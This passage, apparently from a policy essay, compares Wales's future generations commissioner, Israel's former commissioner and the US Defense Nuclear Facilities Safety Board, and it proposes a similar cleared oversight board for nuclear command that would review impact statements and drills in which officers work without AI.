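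Influence therefore depends on argument and publicity. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed a planned motorway around Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion. In 2019 the Welsh first minister cancelled the project because of its cost and environmental impact. Howe's objections were probably one influence among many, but because she had made them in public, he had to deal with them.

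Her remit did not include defence. The British government controls the armed forces and nuclear weapons, and the Welsh law does not cover the Ministry of Defence. Israel, which has never confirmed its nuclear arsenal, had a parliamentary commissioner for future generations from 2001 to 2006. He could request information from the government and ask for time to comment on bills, but his remit also excluded defence and foreign affairs. The Israeli parliament did not replace him when his term ended, and people not yet born could not defend the office.

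Adding defence to the Welsh commissioner's duties would achieve little, because she works mainly by publishing arguments and would have no access to the evidence. A closer model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which the US Congress created in 1988 to oversee the Energy Department's nuclear weapons plants. Its experts have security clearances and can inspect the sites. When the board makes a formal recommendation, the energy secretary has to accept or reject it, normally in public. But the board's task is to protect workers and the public around the plants, not future generations, and it does not oversee the military's command systems.

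A similar board for nuclear command could read the secret impact statements, watch the drills in which officers work without AI, and report to legislators who have clearances. It could announce that it had objected, even if it had to keep its reasons secret. Its members would depend on the armed forces for most of their information and might come to share the military's view of the risks. They also could not tell a foreign government what they had seen, so the board would do more to protect later generations from their own state's mistakes than to persuade a rival to hold back.
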